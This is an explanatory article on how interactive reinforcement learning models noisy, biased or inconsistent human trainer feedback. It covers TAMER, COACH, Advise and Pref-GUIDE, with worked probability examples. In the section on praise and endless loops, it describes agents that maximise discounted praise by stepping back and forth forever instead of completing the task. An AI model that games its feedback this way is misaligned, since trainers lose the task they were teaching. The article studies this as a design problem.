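# Modelling noisy and inconsistent trainer feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

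## What a trainer's feedback is and how it goes wrong

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer helps train a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, by watching it act and responding to what it does. After an action, the trainer usually signals "good" (positive feedback), signals "bad" (negative feedback) or gives no signal (silence). The trainer does not need to know how to program or be able to perform the task. But people press the wrong button, misread what they see and have their own teaching habits, and in many tasks the right action is not obvious even to someone watching closely. Research on feedback models tries to describe these imperfections mathematically, so that the program can learn from signals that are sometimes wrong.

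### The training loop

The method builds on ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent faces a situation, called its state, and takes one of the available actions. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, uses a small version of Pac-Man. The state consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and orientation, and the remaining food pellets. The actions are moves in the four directions. The reward is 10 points for a pellet, 500 for finishing the board, minus 500 for losing and minus 1 for each moment that passes.

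A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The agent tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Because chance often affects the reward, the agent maximizes the expected reward, which is the average over many repetitions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), explains that a human trainer can help because a good reward function is often hard to design, and an agent exploring on its own learns slowly and can do dangerous things. The agent observes the state and acts, and the trainer watches and responds. The agent then records the state, the action and the feedback (silence included) and revises its policy before it acts again. Feedback of this kind is a comment on something the agent has already done. Negative feedback does not tell the agent what it should have done instead, so the agent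 still has to try other actions.

### A dog, a rat and six points

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, designed a task in which even an attentive trainer will often send the wrong signal. A virtual dog stands in the middle of a square, and a rat appears at one of the four edges, which are the task's states. Each edge has six points in a line, and the dog's action is to pick one of them. The rat runs to one of the six at random, whatever the dog does. One point on each edge is the rat's most likely destination, and the others become less likely with distance from it. The dog always catches a rat that lands on the point the dog picked, and its chances drop quickly as the gap widens. The trainer responds after seeing where both animals ended up.

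The rat goes to point r with probability proportional to e^(−(r − b)²/2), where b is the most likely point. A dog at point d then catches the rat with probability e^(−(r − d)²/2). When b is 3, these formulas give the following chances.

| Point | Chance that the rat goes there | Chance of a catch if the dog goes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 26% |
| 2 | 24% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 71% |
| 4 | 24% | 55% |
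| 5 | 5% | 26% |
| 6 | under 1% | 7% |

If a catch earns a reward of 1 and a miss earns 0, the right-hand column is also the expected reward. Point 3 has the highest expected reward, so it is the best action. The other five are suboptimal, though points 2 and 4 are much better than point 6.

He and colleagues name three ways feedback can depart from this reward. First, the trainer may give positive feedback for a suboptimal action that succeeds by luck. For example, the dog goes to point 4, the rat happens to run there too, and the trainer presses "good" when the dog catches it. Second, the trainer may press "bad" when the best available action is unlucky and fails, as when the dog goes to point 3 but the rat runs to point 5 and escapes. Third, the trainer may press nothing because they can't tell a poor choice from bad luck, as when the dog narrowly misses the rat from point 4. He and colleagues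 say that silence may also mean "not bad, but not good either".

This can all happen with a careful trainer. A trainer who presses "good" after every catch and "bad" after every miss praises the dog at point 4 on 55% of its visits and scolds it at point 3 on 29%. If the dog tries each point once, there is a 16% chance that the feedback ranks the two points in the wrong order and a 52% chance that it is the same for both. The same problem occurs in card games. In Texas hold'em, one of He and colleagues' examples, a weak play sometimes wins a lot of money.

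### Slips, misjudgements and teaching choices

The same button press can have different causes, and chance is only one of them. A trainer who presses "good" when the dog goes to point 4 may have hit the wrong key, may believe that point 4 is the best, or may know that point 3 is better but want to encourage a dog that has until now been running to point 6. The agent receives the same signal in each case, but it should not treat the cases alike.

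A slip is a random error by someone who knows the right answer. In their method, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the best action and that noise enters between what the trainer means and what the agent observes. Repeated feedback corrects slips if the trainer is right more often than wrong and the errors are independent, because the correct signals will eventually outnumber the mistaken ones. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats such random error as a matter of precision and suggests measuring it by asking for feedback on the same behaviour several times.

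Repetition does much less to correct a misjudgement, where the error lies in the trainer's belief or way of judging. Someone who wrongly believes that rats favour point 4 will praise the dog every time it goes there.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. This misjudgement bears closely on the lucky and unlucky dog. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a short medical story. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. In one version, his physician decided to go ahead. Participants who read that the operation succeeded rated this decision 1.81 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who read that it failed rated it 0.45, although the odds were the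 same. The gap was somewhat smaller, but still present, among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Reward and punishment follow a similar pattern. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which one player divides $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die favours a selfish split, another a fair split and the third a generous one, but any die can produce any split. The other player can then add to the roller's payoff or subtract from it. Choosing a die is much like the dog's choosing a point, in that it changes the odds but doesn't determine the result. Of the 25 responders who varied their rewards and punishments, 11 went by the outcome alone, 14 by both the outcome and the choice of die, and none by the choice alone. Responders had money at stake, though, and some adjusted payoffs even when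 the roller had no choice of die, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a trainer with nothing to gain.

The readers of the medical story knew the odds, so the outcome should not have changed their view of the decision. The dog's trainer, if he does not know where the rats tend to go, can reasonably take a catch as some evidence that the dog chose well, but not as proof. Over many steps the luck partly evens out, and a trainer who follows outcomes will praise point 3 more often than point 4. But points 2 and 4 will still get more praise than blame, so an agent that treats any point with mostly "good" signals as the right one will end up with three right points, however long the training lasts.

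More of the same feedback won't correct a trainer's misjudgement. Metz and colleagues propose comparing the trainer's feedback with cases whose correct answers the designer already has, to estimate the bias and correct for it. They also report that people tend to give more positive than negative ratings, which this comparison could reveal.

Some differences in feedback come from teaching choices rather than errors. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog training, where many trainers hand out treats freely and rarely punish, so withholding a treat means "no". They separate such habits from mistakes by modelling the response in two stages. The trainer first judges whether the action was right, with some chance of error, and then decides whether to signal or stay silent. The agent needs to interpret these choices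 correctly, because discarding silence as missing data would lose information the trainer meant to give.

People also use the buttons in ways the designer did not intend. According to Najar and Chetouani, trainers who have no other channel tend to use feedback to guide the agent's next action. A trainer might press "good" to urge the dog on when it has only turned towards point 3, and the agent would credit whatever it had done just before. Averaging does not remove this error, because the trainer makes it consistently. Learning improved significantly when trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

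### What "true reward" can mean

To call feedback wrong is to compare it with some standard, usually the "true reward", and the phrase can refer to three different things.

The standard for judging feedback can be the environment's reward, such as rats caught or points in Pac-Man. The designer has written this standard down, so anyone can check feedback against it.

Feedback can express the trainer's present preference. The preferred action, written λ(s), is the action the trainer wants in state s. After two lucky catches at point 4, a trainer may well have λ(s) = 4 even though point 3 is the best action. Feedback of "good" for point 4 is then accurate about what the trainer wants, though it is wrong about how best to catch rats.

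It can also mean what the trainer would want if better informed. After watching a hundred rats, the same trainer would probably switch to point 3, and this informed preference would match the environment's reward. But the two can differ. If a cat sleeps at point 3 and the trainer doesn't want it disturbed, knowing the odds in full won't change the trainer's preference, and the number of catches is the wrong standard.

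Many tasks have no environment reward. In a second task from He and colleagues, a program sets a lamp to one of ten brightness levels while a person reads, watches videos or talks, and the only standard is that person's comfort. Participants were unsure of their own preferences. When they could set the level themselves and found the room too bright, they tended to switch to a very dark setting and then brighten it by comparing levels. He and colleagues had participants stay in the chosen light for a minute before accepting it as final, a modest step from the present preference towards an informed one. However, Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent criteria, such as taste, and they note that researchers dispute whether people have a stable inner reward at all.

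Feedback is evidence about λ(s), the trainer's present preference, so an agent cannot tell from feedback alone that a trainer consistently prefers the wrong point. It needs another source of information. Griffith and colleagues' agent, for example, also learns from the game's reward. Metz and colleagues point out that bias is difficult even to measure when feedback is the only source.

### From feedback to belief

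A feedback model is a formula for the probability of each kind of feedback, given the action the agent took and the action the trainer prefers. A crude model for the dog needs only six numbers, and the ones used here are illustrative.

| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog took the preferred action | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| The dog took any other action | 20% | 50% | 30% |

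The table leads from the preference to the feedback. The agent has to go the other way, since it has the feedback and must work out the preference. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, makes the reversal possible. If the dog took action a and the trainer gave feedback f, then for each candidate point k:

P(λ = k | f, a) = P(f | a, λ = k) × P(λ = k) / Σⱼ P(f | a, λ = j) × P(λ = j)

Each candidate's probability after the signal is its probability before the signal, multiplied by the probability of the signal if that candidate were the preferred action, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to one.

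Suppose the agent starts with no information and gives each of the six points a probability of 17%. The dog goes to point 4 and the trainer says "good". That signal has a probability of 60% if point 4 is the preferred action and 20% if it is not, so point 4 rises to 37.5% and each of the others falls to 12.5%. Next the dog tries point 3 and again hears "good". Points 3 and 4 are now at 30% each and the other four at 10% each. Then the dog returns to point 4 and hears "bad". Point 4 drops to 8%, point 3 rises to 39% and the others rise to 13% each. Despite the contradictory signals, the agent never rules out point 4, and more praise there would raise its probability again.

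Silence makes no difference in this example because it has the same probability in both rows of the table. If the second row were 20%, 20% and 60% instead, silence would count against the action. Silence at the first step would then lower the probability of point 4 from 17% to 9%.

Griffith and colleagues and Loftin and colleagues both use Bayes' rule in this way, but with different feedback models, and the choice of model matters. Multiplying from step to step is valid only if the trainer's preference stays the same and each signal depends only on that preference and the latest action. Metz and colleagues note that real trainers adapt their feedback to the behaviour they have been watching. The model's probabilities must also match the trainer's behaviour. According to the table, praise at point 4 is three times as likely if point 4 is the right answer. For the trainer who simply follows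 catches and misses, the probability of praise at point 4 is 71% if point 4 is the best and 55% if point 3 is, a ratio of only 1.3. After three lucky catches at point 4, an agent using the table would put the odds of point 4 against point 3 at 27 to 1, when the evidence supports about 2 to 1.

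## Deciding what a press of the button stands for

Which signals count as noise depends on what the designer takes a button press to mean. In the six-number model of the dog's trainer, "good" and "bad" indicate whether the action was the preferred one. A designer can also treat the same press as an amount of reward or as a judgement of whether the agent is improving, or use it to compare the agent's current behaviour with what it did a few seconds earlier.

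A trainer who knows that point 3 is best may still press "good" at point 4 to encourage a dog that has always run to point 6. The press is an error if it means "that was the right action", but correct if it means "that was better than usual". In the second case, a program that discounts the signal as a mistake loses useful information.

### Feedback as a number to maximize

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone described in 2009, treats feedback as a number. "Good" counts as 1 and "bad" as −1, and the agent chooses the action that it expects to earn the most. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain the procedure. People take a fraction of a second to react, so the program divides each signal among the actions of the preceding moments. It then fits a function R̂(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback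 for action a in state s, with more weight on recent feedback because the trainer's standards may shift. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmaxₐ R̂(s, a)

On this reading, noise is scatter around an average, and fitting the function to many signals smooths it out, so an occasional mistake does little damage. But any signal below the current prediction lowers that prediction, even if the signal is positive.

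In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) deliberately produced this effect in a small wheeled robot. They trained it with TAMER, first giving it a rapid burst of rewards for staying still when it saw a pink ball, then teaching it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that the predicted feedback for staying still fell below that for moving.

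### Praise and endless loops

TAMER's agent looks no further than the next signal. Most reinforcement learning agents also count later rewards, at a discount. If f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on are the signals to come, such an agent maximizes the expected value of

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. TAMER sets γ to 0. When a designer has written the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9, which lets the agent accept a cost now for a gain later. With human feedback, a high γ can stop the agent from ever finishing its task.

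Feedback is hard to interpret partly because trainers tend to be generous. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, totalled the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative feedback, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more positive than negative feedback.

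Suppose a trainer teaches a dog to walk along a path to a house by pressing "good" for each step forward and doing nothing for a step back. A dog that maximizes total praise will step back and forth forever. It earns an average of 0.5 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Entering the house ends the session and the praise, so the dog would take the last step only if it earned about as much as 50 presses.

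Knox and Stone tested whether real feedback creates such loops. They used models of 19 trainers' feedback from the car task as reward functions for agents with different values of γ. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents at γ = 1 failed at the task but collected more predicted praise than those at γ = 0. Because these trainers had taught short-sighted TAMER agents, Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained agents live in a 30-square maze, with each agent using one of five values of γ. Success again fell as γ rose. Afterwards, 35 of the 42 feedback models (83%) contained a loop with net praise, including half of those from people who had given mostly negative feedback.

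Keeping γ at 0 avoids the problem, but the agent then learns which steps the trainer likes without learning where they lead, and the trainer has to comment on every step. Knox and Stone also tried sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and treating what followed as part of the same run, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 then did about as well as short-sighted ones and learned more about the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way round, but none with γ below 0.9 did.

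To apply this remedy, the program in that experiment recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which would be impractical in a large task. A version that concentrated on squares near the agent did much worse, probably because praise raised the value of familiar squares while unvisited ones stayed at zero.

Trainers mostly keep rewarding an agent that goes round in circles, according to *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). In its task, a virtual dog had to follow a path to a house without stepping into a garden. Thirty-nine people first gave feedback on 24 separate moves, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1). Thirty-six of them produced at least one loop that left the dog better off, even by their own account of which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would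 accept. Their feedback averaged −0.03, so the loops arose because they rewarded the correct steps one by one, not because they were generous overall.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some programs maximized reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of which action the person wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people could reliably teach only the second kind to go into the house. People did not reduce their praise for the programs that were exploiting it. The reward maximizers were able to learn the task when a simulated trainer punished wrong moves and rewarded only arrival at the house. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate what is correct rather than as incentives.

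It is less clear what makes some trainers more generous than others. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a robot's looks matter. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot moving a soft toy, and in half of the recordings the robot failed. They gave an average of 2.65 positive signals for each negative one when the robot had a big-eyed, "cute" face, and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. The difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061, one-sided test), although the paper's conclusion presents it as established. Praise outweighed blame for both faces, and this finding is more secure.

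### Feedback as a judgement of progress

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a trainer judges an action against what the agent normally does. They call such feedback policy-dependent. A trainer can praise an action by an agent that usually does worse, yet criticize the same action in the same state by an agent that usually does better.

They describe it with a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage function:

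A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy. Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, and V^π(s) is the total it can expect if it also uses π to choose its action in s. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour. The dog's choice affects only the current rat, so the advantage is the chance of a catch at the chosen point minus the dog's usual chance.

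| What the dog usually does | Advantage of point 4 | Advantage of point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs to point 6 | +0.48 | +0.64 |
| Picks one of the six points at random | +0.15 | +0.31 |
| Always runs to point 3 | −0.16 | 0 |

Praise for point 4 is correct in the first two rows and wrong in the third. Praise for point 3 should fade to nothing as the dog masters it.

To test whether people respond in this way, MacGlashan and colleagues had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as described. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided it. In the third and final run, every dog took the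 detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers compared their ratings of the first step of the final run, which was identical for everyone.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The sign of the feedback depended on what the dog had done before. Ratings from the group whose dog had behaved badly earlier differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is good evidence against any model in which feedback depends only on the state and the action. However, telling people how good their dog was may have encouraged them to judge by improvement.

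The results fit the advantage function less well. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet these participants gave it clearly negative ratings. They may have lost patience with a dog that kept repeating its mistake. In a task run by Ho and colleagues, people praised correct steps less and less when a dog improved over several days, as the advantage function predicts. But after seven days of perfect performance, when the advantage was zero, they still gave about 0.43 per correct step on a scale from −1 to 1.

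MacGlashan and colleagues built this reading into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). The agent's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and after each signal f the program changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and silence counts as zero and leaves it unchanged. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a), the probability of the action, keeps frequent actions from gaining an advantage just because the agent takes them more often. In practice, the program applies each signal to an action from about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time, and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it.

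If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The same is true if the trainer adds a constant to the feedback for every action in a state. The action probabilities always sum to one, so pushing them all up equally has no net effect on average. Extra praise for only particular actions does harm the policy.

COACH learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who used the strategies COACH was built for, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. Deep COACH, a later version for deep reinforcement learning, also treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

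On this reading, feedback is an error when it misjudges the action relative to the agent's current policy. A lucky catch can still cause such an error, and so can a wrong impression of the agent, because the trainer cannot see the policy and has to infer it from behaviour. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, participants' ratings of the dog's ability followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95. Their ratings of its improvement from one day to the next were much less accurate, at 0.44.

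### Feedback as a label

A program can also ignore amounts and treat each signal as a label that marks an action right or wrong. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, and the method of Loftin and colleagues both do this. The program infers the preferred action, λ(s), from the labels, and any label that does not match it is an error.

This avoids two of the problems with numbers. The program does not add up praise, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised actions. Each "good" also raises the estimated probability that the action is the preferred one, however faint the praise.

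The drawback is that praise meant as encouragement becomes an error. In the dog's six-number model, each "good" at point 4 triples the odds that point 4, rather than a point the dog has not tried, is the preferred action, and each "bad" divides those odds by five. Suppose the trainer praises point 4 three times while the dog is improving and scolds it twice after the dog has mastered point 3. The odds rise 27-fold and then fall 25-fold, ending almost where they began, although the trainer was clear and consistent throughout. Before the scolding starts, the program is also very confident that point 4 is right, when it is not, and the dog may stop trying other points. Early in training, such errors all favour the same near misses, so they are not independent and more feedback would not average them out.

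Some people judge where the learner ends up rather than the action it took. When Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by pattern of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the square the dog had stepped onto, and rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so they had understood the task. They used rewards to mean that the dog was allowed on that square, and a program that treated those rewards as labels for correct moves would be wrong in the same places every time.

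### Feedback as a comparison

If a trainer's standards drift, two signals given close together in time may be comparable even when signals given far apart are not. Ji and Chen (2025) build on this idea in *Pref-GUIDE*. In recordings of 50 people continuously rating agents in three video games, they found that a trainer often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

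Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and pairs each with every other, which makes 45 pairs. In each pair the program records the behaviour with the higher rating as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the whole scale, it records no preference. It then fits a reward function r to the pairs, using a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

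P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The program, not the trainer, makes these comparisons, and only the order of the two ratings matters. If the trainer becomes stricter and lowers every rating by the same amount, the pairs stay the same. Noise now means a pair in the wrong order, and the 5% margin removes the pairs most likely to be misordered.

The fitted reward function lets the agent keep learning after the trainer has left. Ji and Chen compared Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE, an earlier system that predicts the ratings directly. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE produced better agents in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one game, a treasure search. Comparing ratings within a five-second window does not help if the trainer was inattentive throughout. A version that combined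 all 50 people's reward functions by vote did best in every game, but voting suits tasks with a shared goal and would work poorly for learning one person's preferences, such as how bright they like a lamp.

### Two buttons or a scale

Labels need only two buttons, but comparisons need ratings with several levels. Many designers have preferred two buttons because they believed finer ratings were too noisy. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested this belief with 90 online workers, who watched short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

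Workers with two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76% of the clips. Those with the scale repeated their exact score for only 25%, but came within two points of their first score for 78%. Random scores would be that close only 40% of the time, while random presses of two buttons would agree 50% of the time. The scale therefore seems to add detail without making people much less reliable.

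The repeated clips also show that ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the agent's progress. The robot's behaviour was identical in both halves, yet the average rating changed noticeably for 74 of the 90 workers, rising for 48 and falling for 26. A model in which a trainer's standards change only as the agent improves will be wrong about these workers.

Yu and colleagues also checked how well the ratings matched the quantities that TAMER, COACH and label-based methods try to estimate. They found no significant difference between buttons and the scale for any of the three. Because this test compared forms of feedback, it does not show which interpretation of feedback fits people best.

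Scores need some processing before their extra detail helps. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter, STEADY, that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and weights each score by how clearly it belongs to its group. TAMER agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on two-button feedback, in a task where results ranged from −50 to 14. Agents trained on unfiltered scores showed no such advantage.

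### Matching the reading to the task

Treating feedback as a number works best when each action can be judged on its own, as in Tetris, and the trainer keeps the amounts steady. The designer can then use ordinary prediction methods. If the task ends at a goal, the agent should look only one step ahead, or the designer should have the task continue straight into another round when the agent reaches the goal. Adding the feedback to a reward the designer has already written needs further care. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee that an added signal leaves the best policy unchanged applies to signals of a fixed form, and human feedback shifts during training.

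The advantage is the better choice when a trainer watches one agent improve, encourages rough attempts and falls silent once the agent succeeds. It suits behaviour that the agent can refine gradually, such as a robot's movements. But this feedback goes out of date. Praise for point 4 from the dog's first week is a poor guide to what the trainer thinks of point 4 now, so the program cannot simply store old signals and learn from them again. COACH also learns nothing from silence, which is a drawback if the trainer uses silence to mean "no".

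Comparisons are useful when ratings arrive every second or so, the trainer's standards drift, and the agent has to keep learning on its own. A trainer who presses a button twice a minute supplies almost no pairs of ratings within a five-second window.

Treating button presses as labels requires the least from the trainer. Labels suit tasks with a few distinct actions, where the trainer's preferred action in each state stays the same. Old signals therefore remain useful, and the program can combine a few of them by Bayes' rule and estimate how often the trainer errs or stays silent. The dog's task suits labels well, except at point 4, where a trainer has good reasons to press "good" for an action other than the preferred one.

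## Modelling mistakes as a constant error rate

A program that treats each button press as a label needs some measure of how reliable the labels are. The simplest assumption is that every label is equally likely to be wrong, regardless of the state, the action or the time. Advise, the algorithm of Griffith and colleagues, uses this assumption and converts a trainer's contradictory labels into a probability by little more than counting them.

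### Counting "right" and "wrong"

Advise models the trainer with two probabilities. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct, so the error rate ε is 1 − C. The likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer gives a label after an action. Griffith and colleagues also assume that each label refers to the action the agent has just taken and that errors occur independently.

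Suppose a trainer has labelled one action in one state "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the whole record had probability C^r (1 − C)^w. If the action is bad, the roles swap and the record had probability C^w (1 − C)^r. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(good) = C^r (1 − C)^w / (C^r (1 − C)^w + C^w (1 − C)^r)

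Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves a formula that depends only on the difference between the two counts, Δ = r − w:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. With the same lead and C = 0.55, it is 0.65, and the less consistent trainer needs a lead of 21 to reach 0.98. On a good action, n labels produce an average lead of (2C − 1)n, so a lead of 3 takes about five labels at C = 0.8, while a lead of 21 takes about 210 at C = 0.55.

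Because only the difference counts, three "rights" and no "wrongs" give the same result as 103 "rights" and 100 "wrongs". This is correct if C is 0.8. But a trainer with that consistency would almost never split 203 labels so evenly, so the split is much better evidence that the model is wrong than that the action is good, and Advise does not check for this.

L affects how quickly labels accumulate but does not appear in the formula. Silence leaves Δ unchanged, so Advise gets no information when a trainer withholds praise to mean "no".

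At C = 0.5 the formula always returns 0.5, because the labels are random. Below 0.5 the labels are useful again, because the trainer is usually wrong and the program can reverse them. Griffith and colleagues say that, given enough time, any consistency other than 0.5 supplies enough information to find the best policy. This holds only if the program's assumed value of C is on the correct side of 0.5. A program that assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.2 will assign a steadily higher probability to the wrong action.

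### One best action per state

The formula above judges each action separately. If the trainer has a single best action in mind, praise for one action is also evidence against the others, and Advise uses a second version:

P(a is best) ∝ C^(Δₐ) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all other actions)

This is the same as giving each action a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ and dividing by the sum of the weights. At C = 0.8 the weight is 4^Δ. If point 4 in the dog's task has a lead of 3 and the trainer has not yet labelled the other five points, point 4 has a weight of 64 and the others have a weight of 1 each, so the probability of point 4 is 64/69, or 93%. At C = 0.55 its probability is only 27%, up from 17% before any labels.

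For any C above 0.5, the action with the largest Δ ranks highest. The value of C changes only how confident the agent is, which determines how much it keeps exploring and how much weight it gives the feedback relative to what it has learned from the environment's reward.

A reviewer of the paper asked what happens when the trainer wavers between two good actions. Griffith and colleagues replied that the agent still comes to favour both over the rest, but more slowly. The reviewer also raised a harder case, in which a trainer teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for coming near the chain, then for touching it and finally for pulling it, and stops rewarding each earlier step along the way. Griffith and colleagues answered that such praise guides the agent's exploration, and that the agent then settles on its final behaviour by learning from the environment's reward. That answer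 also covers a trainer who encourages the dog at point 4, provided the program can count the rats caught. It does not apply to a task like adjusting the lamp, where feedback is the only source of information.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in Frogger and in their small version of Pac-Man, which had a board of 25 squares. In Frogger, a frog had to cross a board of 16 squares with two moving cars and two water hazards. It earned 500 points for crossing, lost 500 for being hit or falling into the water, and lost 1 for each time step.

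The trainer was a program. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and the program responded with probability L and gave the correct label with probability C. Where a state had several equally good actions, the researchers took 10 points off all but one to satisfy the assumption of a single best action.

They compared Advise with three methods that first convert a label into points. Reward shaping adds the points to the game's reward. Action biasing leaves the reward unchanged and adds the points only when the agent chooses an action. Control sharing sometimes makes the agent take the action with the most feedback points. The table gives the total reward over 300 games relative to an agent that learned from the game alone, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means the feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it reduced the reward.

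| Method | Game | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.47 | 0.17 |
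| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | Pac-Man | 0.34 | 0.01 | −2.87 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.32 | 0.01 |

The published version of this table swaps the L and C values between the infrequent and inconsistent conditions, though its column names are correct. Griffith and colleagues cite the column containing −2.87 in their text as the most extreme case of reduced consistency, and their graphs give that condition as L = 1 and C = 0.55. The table above follows the text and graphs.

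Advise had the best score in six of the eight tests. Its clearest advantage was that bad feedback barely hurt it. At C = 0.55 it learned almost nothing from the trainer, while in Pac-Man the other three methods did much worse than if they had ignored the trainer. Action biasing won clearly in one test, Pac-Man with moderate feedback.

The comparison favoured Advise in that it was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that other settings might work better and tried larger bonuses for action biasing. In Pac-Man, a bonus of 1,000 points beat the baseline with moderate feedback but slowed learning dramatically at C = 0.55, where the best bonus was zero. A designer using action biasing would have to adjust the bonus for each trainer. Advise still sped up learning in a larger game, a Frogger board of 36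 squares with four cars and 33,360 labelled states. The other methods made almost no difference there, because their settings made the influence of feedback fade before the agent had learned the game.

In practice nobody knows C exactly, so Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong estimates when the true consistency was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate of 1.0, which means always accepting the majority label, sped up learning. The trainer in these tests labelled half of all actions, so later labels soon corrected a wrong one. If labels are rare, a single mistake can go uncorrected, and a program that assumes perfect consistency will treat that label as certainly correct. Griffith and colleagues recommend an estimate slightly above the true value.

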